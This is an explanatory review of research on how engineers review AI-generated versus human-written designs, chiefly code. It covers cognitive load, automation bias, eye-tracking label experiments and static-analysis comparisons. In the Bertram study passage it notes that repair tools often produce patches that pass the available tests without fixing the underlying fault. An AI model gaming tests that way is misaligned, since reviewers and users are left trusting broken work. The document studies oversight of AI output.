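# The cognitive load of reviewing AI-generated and human-written engineering designs

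## What a design review demands and how the effort is measured

In a design review, someone other than the author examines a proposed engineering design before anyone builds or releases it. The design may be a mechanical drawing, a circuit, a specification or a change to a program. Engineers have long reviewed each other's designs, and increasingly they review designs generated by AI. Does reviewing an AI-generated design take a different kind or amount of mental effort than reviewing a colleague's, and do reviewers catch more or fewer faults? Most of the controlled evidence comes from software, where reviews happen on a screen and leave a record. There is much less evidence from mechanical, systems and chip design.

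### What the reviewer does

In an invented example, an engineer reviews the design of an aluminium bracket that must hold a 40 kg pump to a steel frame. She first works out how the part does its job, including where the weight enters, which bolts carry it, and which faces the workshop has to machine. She then checks the drawing and the stress calculation against each requirement (load, vibration, weight limit, available space). She also has to look for other faults, because a drawing can meet every written requirement and still have a sharp internal corner that will crack or a bolt head that no spanner can reach. Finally, she approves the drawing, asks for changes or sends it back with questions.

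Gonçalves, Rani and colleagues (2025) observed software review directly in *Code Review Comprehension*, watching ten experienced reviewers think aloud through 25 real reviews from their own queues. One change added a counter for "lazy loads", cases where a program delays fetching data until it is needed. The reviewer guessed from the change's title alone that the code would count lazy loads per request and write the count to a log, and it did. The change added 79 lines across 12 files. The reviewer began at its core, followed the data outwards, and finished by asking for changes.

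In 23 of the 25 reviews, the reviewer built up context first, then inspected the code, then decided. While inspecting, reviewers compared the change with the version they expected and the version they would have thought ideal. Their expectations often came from an earlier conversation with the author, and one team lead said that after such a conversation he only had to check that the change matched what he expected. Some reviewers limited how much they tried to understand by covering only part of a large change, and others by taking a shallow look and relying on automated tests. One reviewer who stopped partway explained that it was "impossible to fit [it] into my head".

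Colleagues had recommended most of these people as great reviewers, so the study is better evidence of good review than of typical review. I expect the broad sequence to carry over to the bracket, but the testing step carries over badly. In four of the sessions the reviewer tested the changed program, and a mechanical reviewer has no equally easy way to try out a part that exists only as a drawing.

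### Cognitive load

Cognitive load is the demand a task places on a person's limited working memory and attention. The educational psychologist John Sweller gave the first full account of it in *Cognitive Load During Problem Solving* (1988), where he argued that conventional problem solving uses up capacity that students need for learning.

The division of cognitive load that matters for reviewers comes from *Cognitive Load Theory, Learning Difficulty, and Instructional Design* (Sweller, 1994). Intrinsic load comes from the difficulty of the material itself, which for a reviewer is the design. Sweller ties it to "element interactivity", the number of things a person must hold in mind together because none makes sense alone. A long vocabulary list is laborious but low in intrinsic load, since a learner can study each word separately. Turning a/b = c into a = cb is a short task, but by Sweller's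 count a beginner has to relate five elements at once. The bracket also has elements that must be considered together. A thicker wall lowers the stress, but it adds weight, shifts the frequency at which the part vibrates and requires longer bolts, so the reviewer can't judge the wall thickness by itself.

Extraneous load comes from how the material is presented and, in a review, also from the tools. Sweller's standard example is a geometry diagram with its solution printed underneath, so that the student spends effort matching lines of text to angles. He also describes an experiment on numerical control programming, which is used to run machine tools. Students did far better when the explanation was set into the diagram than when the two were separate. A reviewer with the drawing in one window and the requirements in another has to do the same kind of matching. Sweller expected extraneous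 load to cause problems mainly when intrinsic load is already high. If he is right, a better layout may help reviewers much more with hard changes than with easy ones.

Sweller (1994) treated intrinsic load as fixed for a given body of material, but conceded that what counts as one element depends on what the learner knows. *Cognitive Architecture and Instructional Design* (Sweller, van Merrienboer and Paas, 2019) includes the person's knowledge in the definition, so intrinsic load changes only if the task or the person's expertise changes. The same design therefore puts a different load on an engineer with ten years on the product than on one who joined last month. Researchers who give AI-generated designs to one group and human-written designs to another have to match the groups on familiarity with the product, or they will mistake a difference in knowledge for a difference in the designs.

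This is a theory of learning. Extending it to review seems reasonable, since reviewers must understand a design before they can judge it, but experiments on students don't show how large the effects are for practising engineers.

### Automation bias

Automation bias is the tendency to accept an automated system's output with less checking than it needs. The term comes from research on cockpit automation by Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and their collaborators. In *Automation*, a report to NASA's Ames Research Center, Skitka distinguishes two kinds of error. In an omission error, a person misses a problem because the automated aid failed to detect it. In a commission error, a person follows the aid's instruction without verifying it, or despite information that contradicts it.

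In her main experiment, 80 undergraduates did a simulated flying task with 100 events that required a response. Half had an aid that prompted them, and half watched the instruments unaided. The experimenters told the aided group that the aid could fail and that the other instruments were always accurate. Aided participants missed an average of 2.44 of the six events for which the aid gave no prompt, compared with 0.18 for the unaided group. On six other events, the aid gave an instruction that the instruments contradicted, and participants followed it an average of 3.92 times.

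The aided group did better over all 100 events, with about 89 correct responses against 84, even though the aid produced a new kind of miss. Aided participants underestimated the aid, guessing that it caught about 81% of events when it caught 94%, yet they still missed the ones it left out. Telling reviewers that a tool is fallible may therefore achieve little. *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, a review of this research, concludes that training and instructions cannot prevent automation bias, and that it affects experts as well as novices.

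*AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024) applies the term to AI systems in general. In Skitka's cockpit, participants could check the situation on gauges that were independent of the aid. But when an AI system has produced the design, the stress calculation and the test report together, the evidence a design reviewer would use to check for an error may come from the same source as the error.

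### What each measure captures

Nobody can observe cognitive load directly, so researchers infer it from what reviewers report, how their bodies respond and how they perform.

The most common instrument is the NASA-TLX, a questionnaire that Hart and Staveland published in 1988. People rate the task they have just finished on mental demand, physical demand, time pressure, their own performance, effort and frustration, and many researchers simply average the six ratings. The questionnaire is easy to administer and records how the work felt. But a single rating at the end hides the moments of highest load, and a reviewer annoyed by a slow tool can score as high as one struggling with a hard design. Skitka's participants, who answered a shorter questionnaire of her own, rated difficulty and effort about the same with and without the aid, although their errors differed greatly.

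Cass and Prabhu (2023), in *Looking beyond Self-Reported Cognitive Load*, compared the NASA-TLX with pupil size, which tends to grow with mental effort. Ten mechanical engineering students spent an hour designing a 3D-printable phone holder. The gap between a student's largest and smallest pupil size was wider during computer-aided design than during note-writing or simulating the print. Neither the overall NASA-TLX score nor average pupil size differed significantly between activities. Cass and Prabhu conclude that researchers should combine measures, which is sensible, but I wouldn't rely on the pupil result. Ten students is very few, and the gap between largest and smallest size tends to grow with recording time, so an activity could show a wider gap just because it took longer. Pupils also respond to light, emotion and decision-making. The study also measured designing, which is a different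 task from reviewing.

Eye trackers also record fixations, the moments when the eye rests on one spot. Researchers use total fixation time as a measure of processing effort. It is especially useful for locating that effort, since it can show that a reviewer spent forty seconds on one function and two on the next, but it cannot show why. A long time may reflect subtle logic, a badly named variable or a wandering mind, and the total rises with the length of the document. Saccade length, the distance the eye jumps between fixations, gives some information about reading style. Short jumps are consistent with close, line-by-line reading, and long ones with skimming, searching or comparing distant parts. Saccade length also depends heavily on layout, so a reviewer of a large drawing will make long jumps however carefully she works. Both measures appear in the eye-tracking experiments on author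 labels.

Load can also be measured by reaction time to a secondary signal. The participant does the main task and presses a button whenever a light or tone appears. A slower press suggests that the main task has left less capacity to spare. This method comes closest to testing the limited-capacity idea directly, and it can follow load from moment to moment. Sweller cites experiments of this type by Halford, Maybery and Bain on problems such as "a is larger than b, b is larger than c, which is largest?", which support the prediction that load peaks when people combine the two statements. However, the signal interrupts the review it is supposed to measure. Some participants will also favour the button over the design, and their quick presses will then look like low load. Researchers have nonetheless used the method to test AI assistance for reviewers.

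Brain imaging includes functional MRI, which tracks blood flow in a scanner, and electroencephalography (EEG), which records electrical activity at the scalp. *Using Biometrics to Understand AI-Assisted Coding Performance and its Perception* (Burelli, Calefato and colleagues, 2026) summarises the earlier work on programmers. It reports that cyclomatic complexity, a standard count of the independent paths through a program, showed no significant correlation with brain activity, while measures of size and vocabulary did correlate with load. This complicates attempts to estimate load from the code alone.

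Burelli and colleagues had 60 computer science students write Java with and without ChatGPT. Their main EEG index was the ratio of theta waves (4–8 Hz) to alpha waves (8–12 Hz), which rises with mental demand. With AI help, that ratio was lower, but only in the first of the two tasks. Blink rate, which tends to fall under load, was higher with AI help, but only in the second task. Burelli and colleagues interpreted both results as reduced engagement. The evidence is suggestive at best, because neither effect appeared in both tasks. The students were also writing code with an assistant, and a reviewer checking finished work might well show the opposite.

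Companies already have elapsed review time, but it is the hardest measure to interpret. A long review can reflect harder work, more care or an interruption, while a short one can reflect an easy design or a reviewer who gave up. The reviewers whom Gonçalves and colleagues observed sometimes stopped when they ran out of time or energy, and one said that he trusted the automated tests for a really big change. The changes with the highest intrinsic load can therefore get less reading per line. Interpreting review time requires a count of what the reviewer found and missed.

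### Sensitivity and criterion

Counting the faults found is not enough either, because a reviewer who flags everything finds them all. Signal detection theory, a standard tool of experimental psychology, deals with this by separating two quantities. Sensitivity, written d′, is how well a reviewer tells faulty elements from sound ones. Criterion, written c, is how much evidence the reviewer needs before flagging a fault. Both come from the hit rate, which is the share of faulty elements flagged, and the false-alarm rate, which is the share of sound elements flagged:

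d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

c = −½[z(hit rate) + z(false-alarm rate)]

The function z converts a proportion into a position on the standard normal curve, so z(0.5) = 0 and z(0.84) is about 1. A d′ of zero means the reviewer flags sound and faulty elements at the same rate. A positive c means the reviewer is reluctant to flag elements, and a negative c means the reviewer flags them readily.

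Suppose a design has 100 elements, 10 of them faulty, and a reviewer flags 7 of the faulty elements and 9 of the 90 sound ones. The hit rate is 0.70 and the false-alarm rate is 0.10, with z values of 0.524 and −1.282, so d′ = 0.524 + 1.282 = 1.81 and c = −½(0.524 − 1.282) = 0.38. Now suppose the same reviewer is told that a machine made the design, and flags 8 faulty elements and 15 sound ones. The last row of the table shows a reviewer who flags 8 faulty elements but still only 9 sound ones.

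| Case | Faults flagged, of 10 | Sound elements flagged, of 90 | d′ | c |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Not told who made the design | 7 | 9 | 1.81 | 0.38 |
| Told that a machine made it | 8 | 15 | 1.81 | 0.06 |
| Finds one more fault, no more false alarms | 8 | 9 | 2.12 | 0.22 |

With the label, d′ stayed the same and c dropped, so the reviewer became more suspicious but no better at telling faults from sound work. The reviewer raised seven more flags and found one more fault, so counting only the faults found would make the label seem to have improved the review. The extra flags may still be worthwhile for a part whose failure would kill someone, but may not be for a routine change where a colleague has to answer every flag. Automation bias would typically raise c, leading the reviewer to accept more.

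To use these formulas, an experimenter has to know which elements are faulty and decide what counts as an element. That decision is easy enough for lines of code but fairly arbitrary for a drawing, where counting dimensions instead of features changes the false-alarm rate. With only ten faults, and assuming the elements are independent, the standard error on the shift in c above is about 0.33 for one reviewer. That is roughly the size of the shift itself, so a real study needs many reviewers or many more faults.

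### Three sources of a difference

Suppose a company finds that its engineers take longer to review AI-generated designs than human-written ones, and also miss more flaws in them. This could have at least three causes, and testing each one requires a different experiment.

A label effect is a change in review caused by telling reviewers that a machine made the work. To isolate it, an experimenter gives every reviewer the same designs and randomly attributes each one to an AI system or to a colleague. Any difference in load, d′ or c between the two labels then comes from reviewers' beliefs about who made the design. This is the cleanest of the experiments, but it requires deceiving some participants, and some will disbelieve a label that doesn't fit the style of the work.

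An artefact effect comes from real differences between machine-made and human-made designs. To measure it, the experimenter collects designs of both kinds for the same requirements and hides who made them. Planting identical faults in both sets makes scoring easy, but machines and people may make different mistakes, and this method removes that difference, which is one of those most worth studying. Keeping the natural faults preserves it, but someone then has to find them all before the experiment can start. Reviewers may also guess the source from the style, so the experimenter should ask them afterwards what they guessed.

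A workflow effect comes from volume, pace or the lack of an author to question. To test for it, the experimenter holds the designs and the label constant and varies how many designs arrive in an hour, or whether someone who understands the design is available to answer questions. Having someone to ask may matter, since several reviewers interviewed by Gonçalves and colleagues said that agreeing on an approach with the author beforehand made the review more efficient.

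The effects can also interact. A label might matter little for the first design of the morning and a lot for the twentieth, and only an experiment that varies both the label and the number of designs reviewed would show it. Company records mix all three effects, because AI-generated designs usually carry a label, differ in content and arrive faster.

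## How being told that a machine made the work changes the review

Researchers have run experiments on the label effect since at least 2020, always with program code. To the reviewers, "a machine" meant a specialised bug-repair tool in 2020 and, by 2026, a large language model (LLM), the kind of system many programmers now use every day.

### Repair tools as authors

Huang, Leach and colleagues (2020), in *Biases and Differences in Code Review using Medical Imaging and Eye-Tracking*, showed 60 pull requests to 37 computer science students as they lay in an MRI scanner. A pull request is a change that its author submits for review before it becomes part of the code base. People had written all of these pull requests, which came from real open-source projects and changed 2.7 lines on average. Before each one, the student saw a photograph of a man, a photograph of a woman or a computer avatar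 that stood for an automated repair tool, and then had 25 seconds to accept or reject the change. Two versions of the experiment paired the same change with different supposed authors.

The students accepted 78.0% of the changes with a machine label, 79.7% of those with a man's photograph and 84.4% of those with a woman's. Huang and colleagues conclude that reviewers are biased against machines, citing a gap of 4 percentage points between the machine label and the human ones. The data support this only weakly. The difference across the three labels was statistically significant, but most of it comes from the high rate for women. The gap between the machine label and the man's photograph is under two points on roughly 570 decisions each, and chance could easily produce it. Comparing the machine label with both human labels together gives a p-value of about 0.05, but that calculation treats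 every decision as independent, although each student made up to 60.

Students in Huang and colleagues' study spent an average of 21.7 seconds reviewing a change, whether it was labelled as written by a machine or by a man, though the 25-second limit left little time for a label to slow them down. Among the 24 students with usable eye-tracking data, the author label had no significant effect on the overall number of fixations, total fixation time or saccade length. The study used brain scans only to compare responses to men's and women's pull requests, so the scans can't show whether students responded differently to the machine label.

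The machine label changed the students' opinions much more than their behaviour. In a questionnaire afterwards, they described the machine-labelled changes as worse 23 times and as better 8 times. One student found them "more confusing and harder to read", although they were all human-written.

Bertram, Hong and colleagues (2020), in *Trustworthiness Perceptions in Code Review*, gave reviewers more time and material. Ten students each reviewed six patches (small changes that fix a bug) to jFreeChart, a Java library for drawing charts. They had up to ten minutes per patch and could browse the whole code base. The bug report listed the patch's author as either jGenProg, a repair tool, or "David Gilbert", an invented programmer.

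The main outcomes were almost the same for both labels. Students spent 348 seconds on a machine-labelled patch and 350 on a human-labelled one, and they correctly judged 65% of the machine-labelled patches and 60% of the human-labelled ones. However, the ten students made only about 30 decisions per label in total. Even if those decisions were independent, the 95% confidence interval on the five-point difference would run from about −20 to +30 points, so the study could easily have missed a sizeable effect on accuracy.

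Bertram and colleagues found that students spent more of their time on the unit tests, which are short programs that each check one piece of code, when a patch was labeled as machine-made, and more on the patched code itself when it was labeled as human-written. This makes some sense, since repair tools are known for producing patches that pass the available tests without fixing the underlying fault. However, the paper reports p < 0.05 for the overall shift, while its F(1,5) = 2.149 corresponds to a p-value of about 0.20 if the printed degrees of freedom are right. A separate test of the time spent on the patched class and its methods did reach significance.

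The students scored human-labelled patches higher on readability and style, but ranked machine-labelled patches higher on overall quality and felt more comfortable giving critical tasks to the tool.

### When the machine was Copilot

In *How Readable is Model-generated Code?*, Al Madi (2022) tracked programmers' eyes while they worked either with GitHub Copilot, an assistant that writes code from comments and surrounding code, or with a human partner. The programmers made fewer and shorter fixations with Copilot, which Al Madi interprets as less visual attention to the generated code. The code and the way of working also differed between the two conditions, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of knowing that a machine wrote the code. The programmers were also accepting suggestions as they wrote, rather than reviewing finished code. Still, the result is a reason not to assume that people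 always look harder at a machine's work.

In *A Study on Developer Behaviors for Validating and Repairing LLM-Generated Code*, Tang, Chen and colleagues (2024) isolated the effect of knowing that a machine wrote the code. They gave 28 participants, most of them students, the same Copilot-written code in three small Java projects. They had chosen prompts (written instructions to the tool) that made Copilot produce errors. In a zoo-management program, for example, the code for creating a lion set the colour of its feathers. Participants had 20 minutes per project to find and fix the errors, and could use Copilot to help. Half knew from the start that Copilot had written the code. The other 14 were told nothing about its origin, and 11 of them said afterwards that they hadn't realised it was machine-made.

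The informed group fixed 57.7% of the bugs, against 44.6% for the uninformed group. They also worked harder, with a fixation time of 254 seconds per task against 207 and a self-rated effort of 6.4 against 5.6 on the NASA-TLX. The groups did not differ significantly on the other five NASA-TLX scales.

This is the only one of these experiments in which a machine label raised both effort and performance, but none of the differences would survive a standard correction for multiple comparisons. Tang and colleagues compared the two groups on about two dozen measures, and the smallest p-value was 0.017. Informed participants may also have fixed more bugs because they used Copilot more, rather than because they read more carefully. They called on it 11.2 times per task during the repair, against 6.1 for the uninformed group (p = 0.093). The score counts only successful repairs, so it is a weaker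 measure of detection than it first appears, since someone who spots a fault but runs out of time gets no credit.

The participants disagreed about how a label would affect their workload. One expected to be more careful and more worried, while another expected less work because he would trust the repetitive blocks and concentrate on the logic.

Tang and colleagues also conclude that informed participants paid more attention to the prompts, which appeared in the code as comments. But they report the ratio of time on code to time on comments as 0.233 for the informed group and 0.179 for the uninformed group. This would mean the informed group spent relatively less time on the comments, so either the ratio or the conclusion is reversed.

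### Human-written code with an LLM label

*Same Scrutiny, More Time* (Khojah, Gomes de Oliveira Neto and colleagues, 2026) reports the experiment most informative to a company whose engineers review LLM-generated code. The 32 participants were practitioners from 20 organisations, with an average of seven years of experience. Each reviewed four Python files of about 77 lines, presented as pull requests, and had up to ten minutes per file.

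The code came from two popular open-source projects, in versions that predate ChatGPT and Copilot, so people had written it. Khojah and colleagues planted faults and poor style in it, including wrong checks, faulty initial values and badly named functions. They supplied no tests, so participants had to judge the code by reading it.

They then picked seven segments of 2 to 25 lines. Each participant saw labels in two of the four files, and the experimenters rotated the labels so that every segment appeared with a label for some participants and without one for others. The label was a highlighted block that named an invented tool, CodeForgeAI, as the author and gave a date, a time and the prompt that had supposedly produced the code.

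Participants looked at labelled segments for longer. The estimated effect is 0.33 on a logarithmic scale (95% credible interval 0.09 to 0.56), or roughly 39% more fixation time (9% to 75%) before the model adjusts for particular segments. The effect varied widely between segments. On a six-line segment with nested conditions, the label added about 5 seconds to an average of 15. On a 25-line segment, it added about 15 seconds, an increase of 60%. On short, simple code, the difference was negligible.

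Khojah and colleagues infer that a label adds more review time as code becomes more complex. This is plausible, but it rests on seven segments that differed in length, difficulty and planted faults all at once. The 60% figure comes from one of them, so it is a poor basis for planning review time for a thousand-line pull request.

Average saccade length hardly changed. The estimated effect was 0.01, with an interval from −0.07 to 0.10, and saccades were around 85 to 110 pixels long with or without a label. Khojah and colleagues take short saccades as a sign of thorough reading, so they conclude that participants spent more time without being more thorough. The measure can't quite support that conclusion, because someone who reads a function line by line twice has surely been more thorough than someone who reads it once, but makes saccades of the same length. The data do rule out a large switch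 from skimming to close reading.

In interviews afterwards, 20 of the 32 participants said the label hadn't changed how they reviewed. The other 12 said it had changed what they looked for. Those who trusted LLMs more expected sound logic but poor style or inconsistency with the rest of the code, so they checked readability and conventions. Those who trusted them less focused on whether the logic was correct. One developer explained that tests and automated checks usually catch human mistakes, but AI-generated code might pass them and still be wrong.

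Reviewers' stated trust in LLM-generated code was a poor predictor of how long they spent reviewing it. A test manager with six years of experience said that he trusted LLM-generated code more than human-written code and paid it little attention unless he had time to spare, but he spent more time on the segments labelled as LLM-generated.

### The prompt as part of the design

Khojah and colleagues included the prompt mainly to make the label look realistic, but 14 participants used it in their reviews. Five treated it as a requirement, seven as documentation and two as both.

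Reviewers who treated the prompt as a requirement went back and forth between it and the code to check that they matched. This could reveal mismatches. For example, one prompt asked for a conversion from Celsius to kelvin, but the description inside the function mentioned Fahrenheit. When a mismatch appeared, some reviewers also asked whether the tool had misunderstood the request or the person had asked for the wrong thing.

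Reviewers who treated the prompt as documentation read it first to learn what the code was for, then moved on to the code and looked back at the prompt less. Some of them also reviewed the prompt. One developer commented that it was unclear, reasoning that AI "makes things up" when the prompt is vague.

In both uses, reviewers can get from the prompt some of what reviewers in the study by Gonçalves and colleagues learned by talking to the author. The prompt is a poor substitute for that conversation when it misstates what the system needs, because code that follows the prompt will still pass a check against it.

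Khojah and colleagues recommend that companies store prompts separately, link them to the code they produced, and let reviewers open them on demand. Putting prompts in comments would clutter the code, and comments are impractical for the long conversations that much generated code now comes from.

### What the label changed besides belief

The popularity of the prompt makes the main result harder to interpret. Khojah and colleagues wanted to measure the effect of believing that an LLM wrote the code, but the labelled version also had highlighting, which draws the eye, and a prompt, which gives the reader a short specification to compare with the code. The stated segment lengths match the code alone, so the extra fixation time probably doesn't include reading the label. But anyone who checks code against a prompt will look at the code longer, whoever wrote it. A fairer test would use the same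 highlighting and prompt in both versions and change only the named author.

A related weakness is that the control code was unlabelled rather than marked as human-written, and in 2026 a reviewer might suspect AI involvement in either. The briefing reduced this problem by describing a company that allowed programmers to use its internal chatbot only if they labelled the generated code, which implied that a person had written the rest. If some participants doubted that everyone followed this rule, they would have seen less contrast between the two versions, and the true label effect would be larger than the measured one.

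In *Where AI Use Is Normalized, Author Seniority but Not AI Disclosure Biases* (2026), participants reviewed four pieces of code, each with a message stating either that AI had helped generate it or, as an explicit control, that the author had used no AI. The experimenters randomised this statement and the author's seniority separately. Seniority biased the reviews, but disclosing AI use did not.

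This result conflicts with Khojah and colleagues less directly than it might seem to. The disclosure was a single line about assistance, attached to a named human author, with no highlighting or prompt. Participants also rated quality, readability and security, and a reviewer can read more slowly and still give the same rating. However, the result makes it more likely that the form of the label caused part of the extra fixation time.

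A machine label may also change how reviewers judge the person who submitted the work. In *The Hidden Penalty of Using AI at Work* (2025), 1,026 engineers evaluated identical Python code that another engineer had supposedly written with or without AI. They rated the engineer's competence 9% lower on average when they believed the engineer had used AI, and the penalty was larger for women and older workers. Programmers who know this have a reason to hide their use of AI, so companies that rely on them to label their own code may get inaccurate labels.

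The most serious gap in the experiment by Khojah and colleagues is that they planted faults in every file but did not score whether participants found them. They also told participants that their performance would not be assessed. With the extra time, participants may have found more faults, raised more false alarms, done both or done neither. Because the analysis covers only the seven segments, the published results also do not show whether participants reviewed the whole file for longer or spent a few seconds less on the unlabelled code around those segments.

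### Urgency as a comparison

Yabesi, Amini and colleagues (2026), in *An Eye for Trust*, reused the six jFreeChart patches with 37 students and scored their decisions. The patches were labelled by urgency and by the seniority of their human author, and all the reported tests concern those two labels. One sentence in the methods section describes participants fixing bugs with help from either a peer or Copilot, and one figure caption mentions greater visual effort on outputs and errors with Copilot. Neither matches the experiment described in the rest of the paper, so the caption isn't usable evidence about AI.

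The urgency label is still a helpful comparison because it was also a few words attached to unchanged code. When a patch was labeled "high priority", students spent 449 seconds on it instead of 406, their total fixation time rose from 236 to 271 seconds, and they rated its quality higher. They judged 70% of high-priority patches and 63% of low-priority ones correctly, but the difference was not significant. With about 111 decisions at each level, the confidence interval for that seven-point gap runs from roughly −5 to +19 points. The extra effort may not have improved accuracy, or it may have produced a worthwhile improvement that 37 students were too few to confirm.

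The seniority label did not significantly change time or accuracy. Students looked more at the relevant methods when the author was labelled a "Senior Developer" on $100 an hour. Bertram and colleagues similarly found that a label shifted attention without increasing the total.

### Where effort, trust and performance diverge

The table sets out the four experiments that attributed code to a machine and tracked reviewers' eyes.

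| Study | Time and effort with a machine label | Opinions and decisions | Performance |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Huang and colleagues, 37 students | 21.7 s, the same as for a man's label | 78.0% accepted, against 79.7% (man) and 84.4% (woman); more negative comments | Not scored |
| Bertram and colleagues, 10 students | 348 s against 350 s; more of it on tests | Lower readability and style ratings, higher overall quality rating | 65% correct against 60%, not significant |
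| Tang and colleagues, 28 mostly student participants | Fixation time 254 s against 207 s; effort rating 6.4 against 5.6 | Mixed expectations about workload | 57.7% of bugs fixed against 44.6% |
| Khojah and colleagues, 32 practitioners | Longer fixation, by up to 60% on one segment | 12 of 32 changed what they looked for | Not scored |

Time and effort rose in the two experiments with LLMs and stayed level in the two with repair tools. Reviewers may be more wary of LLMs, and many have had experiences with them that would justify it, but other differences between the experiments could also explain the result. Tang and colleagues asked people to repair the code, Khojah and colleagues highlighted it, and the 25-second limit in the scanner would have hidden a slowdown. None of these studies tested the explanation directly by attributing the same code to an LLM and to an older repair tool.

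In almost every study, reviewers' trust in the machine did not match the effort they put into the review. The students in the scanner criticised machine-labelled code without spending longer on it. The students reviewing jFreeChart found machine-labelled code harder to read, yet were more willing to give the tool a critical task. The test manager trusted the LLM but still looked longer. A company that surveys its engineers about their trust in AI will therefore learn little about how they review AI output.

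The four studies provide the least evidence about reviewers' performance. Two didn't score it, one found no significant difference but had far too small a sample to settle the matter, and one found an improvement that could come from heavier use of Copilot. There is moderate evidence that an LLM label makes reviewers spend more effort, but only weak evidence that it makes them catch more faults. No one has shown that the label is useless for detection, either.

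### Why more effort may not find more faults

*3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (2026), a theory built from practitioners' online discussions, proposes that scepticism towards AI code makes reviews deeper, and that deeper reviews are more effective but less efficient. The loss of efficiency fits the longer fixation times. The gain in effectiveness still needs testing, but there is some reason to expect it. Khojah and colleagues cite an earlier eye-tracking study by Chandrika and colleagues in which reviewers who looked longer at buggy code found more bugs. This is a correlation, though, and reviewers who have already noticed a problem will naturally keep looking at it.

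The extra effort can fail to improve detection. To recognise a fault, a reviewer has to know what the code should do, and being told only that an LLM wrote it adds nothing to that knowledge. The label gives the reviewer a reason to be suspicious, which would typically lower the criterion c and leave sensitivity d′ unchanged. The prompt, however, does carry information about the purpose of the code. If labels with prompts improved detection and labels without them did not, that would be strong evidence that this information caused the improvement.

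A label also changes how reviewers interpret anything unusual. A game developer in the study by Khojah and colleagues said that when a person has written strangely complex code, he assumes there is "probably a reason behind it", but that similar code from an AI immediately strikes him as odd. He then has to work out whether the complexity serves any purpose, which takes time and working memory even when the code is fine. People had written all the code in this experiment, so reviewers may have spent some of the extra time questioning complexity that was justified.

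This mechanism could easily carry over to mechanical design. The engineer reviewing the pump bracket might accept an unexplained rib on a colleague's drawing, but spend ten minutes on the same rib if she believed an AI system had added it. The size of the effect may differ, because these experiments all used code, where a label can sit beside the lines it refers to, while a label on a drawing would normally apply to the whole part.

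Expectations can also lead reviewers to look in the wrong place. A reviewer who believes that LLMs write sound logic in poor style will spend the extra seconds on names and formatting, and may miss a reversed condition. A reviewer who believes the opposite may miss a breach of the team's conventions. Across a group, the gains and losses could cancel out, leaving the average detection rate unchanged. Something similar could have happened with the repair tools. If a tool's patches tend to pass the tests without fixing the fault, a reviewer who responds to the label by studying the tests is looking at the least informative evidence.

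Khojah and colleagues found that their participants' employers had policies requesting extra care with LLM-generated code but didn't define it, so engineers decided for themselves what it meant. Some checked the code against its intended purpose, some looked for quality problems, and many reviewed it as they always had.

The effect may depend on labels being uncommon. In the experiment by Khojah and colleagues, half of the files had no label, so a labelled segment stood out. In a team where nearly every pull request is labelled as AI-generated, reviewers can no longer use the label to decide where to look, and putting the extra effort into everything would make review take much longer. None of these experiments followed reviewers for more than one session.

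Studying detection further requires experiments that score both kinds of mistake. *Plausible Is Not Enough* (2026) lists one such experiment in its table of earlier work. Singh and colleagues gave 385 developers proposed code revisions of varying complexity, labelled as human or AI, and examined whether the developers accepted the correct ones and the incorrect ones. Those two acceptance rates are enough to calculate d′ and c for each label.

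## How faults in AI-generated code differ and whether reviewers catch them

The label experiments kept the code the same, whereas an artefact effect would come from real differences between AI-generated and human-written code. Researchers have counted such differences across hundreds of thousands of functions, the named blocks of code that make up a program. There is much less evidence about which faults reviewers catch.

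### What analysis tools flag

Cotroneo, Improta and Liguori (2025), in *Human-Written vs. AI-Generated Code*, compared 507,044 functions in Python and Java. The human versions came from 16,928 open-source projects. Three language models, ChatGPT (as of April 2023), DeepSeek-Coder and Qwen2.5-Coder, wrote their own versions from the original description and signature (the line that gives a function's name and inputs). The study used static analysers, programs that look for suspicious patterns in code without running it. Pylint and PMD checked for general defects, and Semgrep for security weaknesses.

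*What is the Difference Between Me and You?* (Improta, Liguori and Cotroneo, 2026) reused this material and added 280,518 functions in C, with OpenAI's gpt-oss-20B in place of ChatGPT. For Python and Java, the two papers therefore count as one piece of evidence. The table gives the share of functions in which an analyser flagged at least one problem.

| Language and type of problem | Human | OpenAI model | DeepSeek-Coder | Qwen2.5-Coder |
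| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Python, defects | 55.5% | 38.7% | 61.0% | 62.5% |
| Python, security | 5.6% | 8.0% | 8.0% | 5.7% |
| Java, defects | 34.3% | 35.3% | 69.9% | 27.2% |
| Java, security | 3.0% | 8.2% | 19.6% | 6.1% |
| C, defects | 45.9% | 42.4% | 49.3% | 46.0% |
| C, security | 8.9% | 9.4% | 9.1% | 6.7% |

For general defects, the choice of model matters more than whether a person or a model wrote the code. Cotroneo and colleagues conclude that models do better than people in Python on average, but only ChatGPT did; the other two models did worse. The security results are more consistent in Python and Java, where all three models had more flagged functions than people, though Qwen had only slightly more in Python. The C results are mixed, and the human code had the most high-severity findings (13,565, against 5,941 to 11,491 for the models), mainly because of buffer overflows,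 where a program writes past the end of the memory set aside for the data.

Human and AI-generated code also differ in the kinds of fault they contain. In Java, the analysers most often flagged human code for tangled control flow, and model code for leftover debugging output and unused function inputs. The models' Python had 7,318 to 13,419 command injection vulnerabilities, which let an attacker run commands on the machine, compared with 2,243 in the human code. In C, the models produced fewer buffer overflows than people but more race conditions, faults that depend on the timing of two operations.

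Part of this result comes from the study's method. The prompt specified each function's inputs, and Improta and colleagues suggest that the models copied them into the code without using them. An AI agent that chooses a function's inputs itself has less reason to include unused ones. Nearly half of the findings in human-written Python (202,259 of 429,247) come from a single rule against using parts of a program that its author has marked as internal. Programmers often break this rule on purpose.

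Counting findings per function also makes the models look better, because their functions were about half as long as the human ones. Without that one rule, a rough calculation from the published averages gives 62 findings per thousand lines of human Python and 92 per thousand lines of ChatGPT's.

Improta and colleagues think the missing lines are mostly error handling, unusual cases and input checks. They didn't measure this directly, and the comparison is a little unfair, because the human author knew the whole project and the model saw only a short description. A short function with few branches has a low intrinsic load, so it feels easy to review. But if Improta and colleagues are right, it may lack necessary checks, and nothing on the screen would show the reviewer that they are missing.

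### A newer model

The same benchmark shows that these profiles go out of date quickly. Improta and colleagues tested Claude Opus 4.8, which Anthropic released in May 2026, on 600 tasks drawn from a set on which at least two of the older models had produced the same type of problem.

Claude's functions were 99% as long as the human ones in Python, 95% in Java and 79% in C. The analysers found 933 defects in Claude's code and 947 in the human code. But 30.2% of Claude's functions had security findings, compared with 22.7% of the human ones. The gap was clearest in Python, at 28.0% compared with 15.5%.

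These rates don't represent ordinary work, because the selection favours tasks that are difficult for models. But they suggest that a reviewer who learned from 2023 output to look for short functions with unused inputs would now be looking for the wrong signs.

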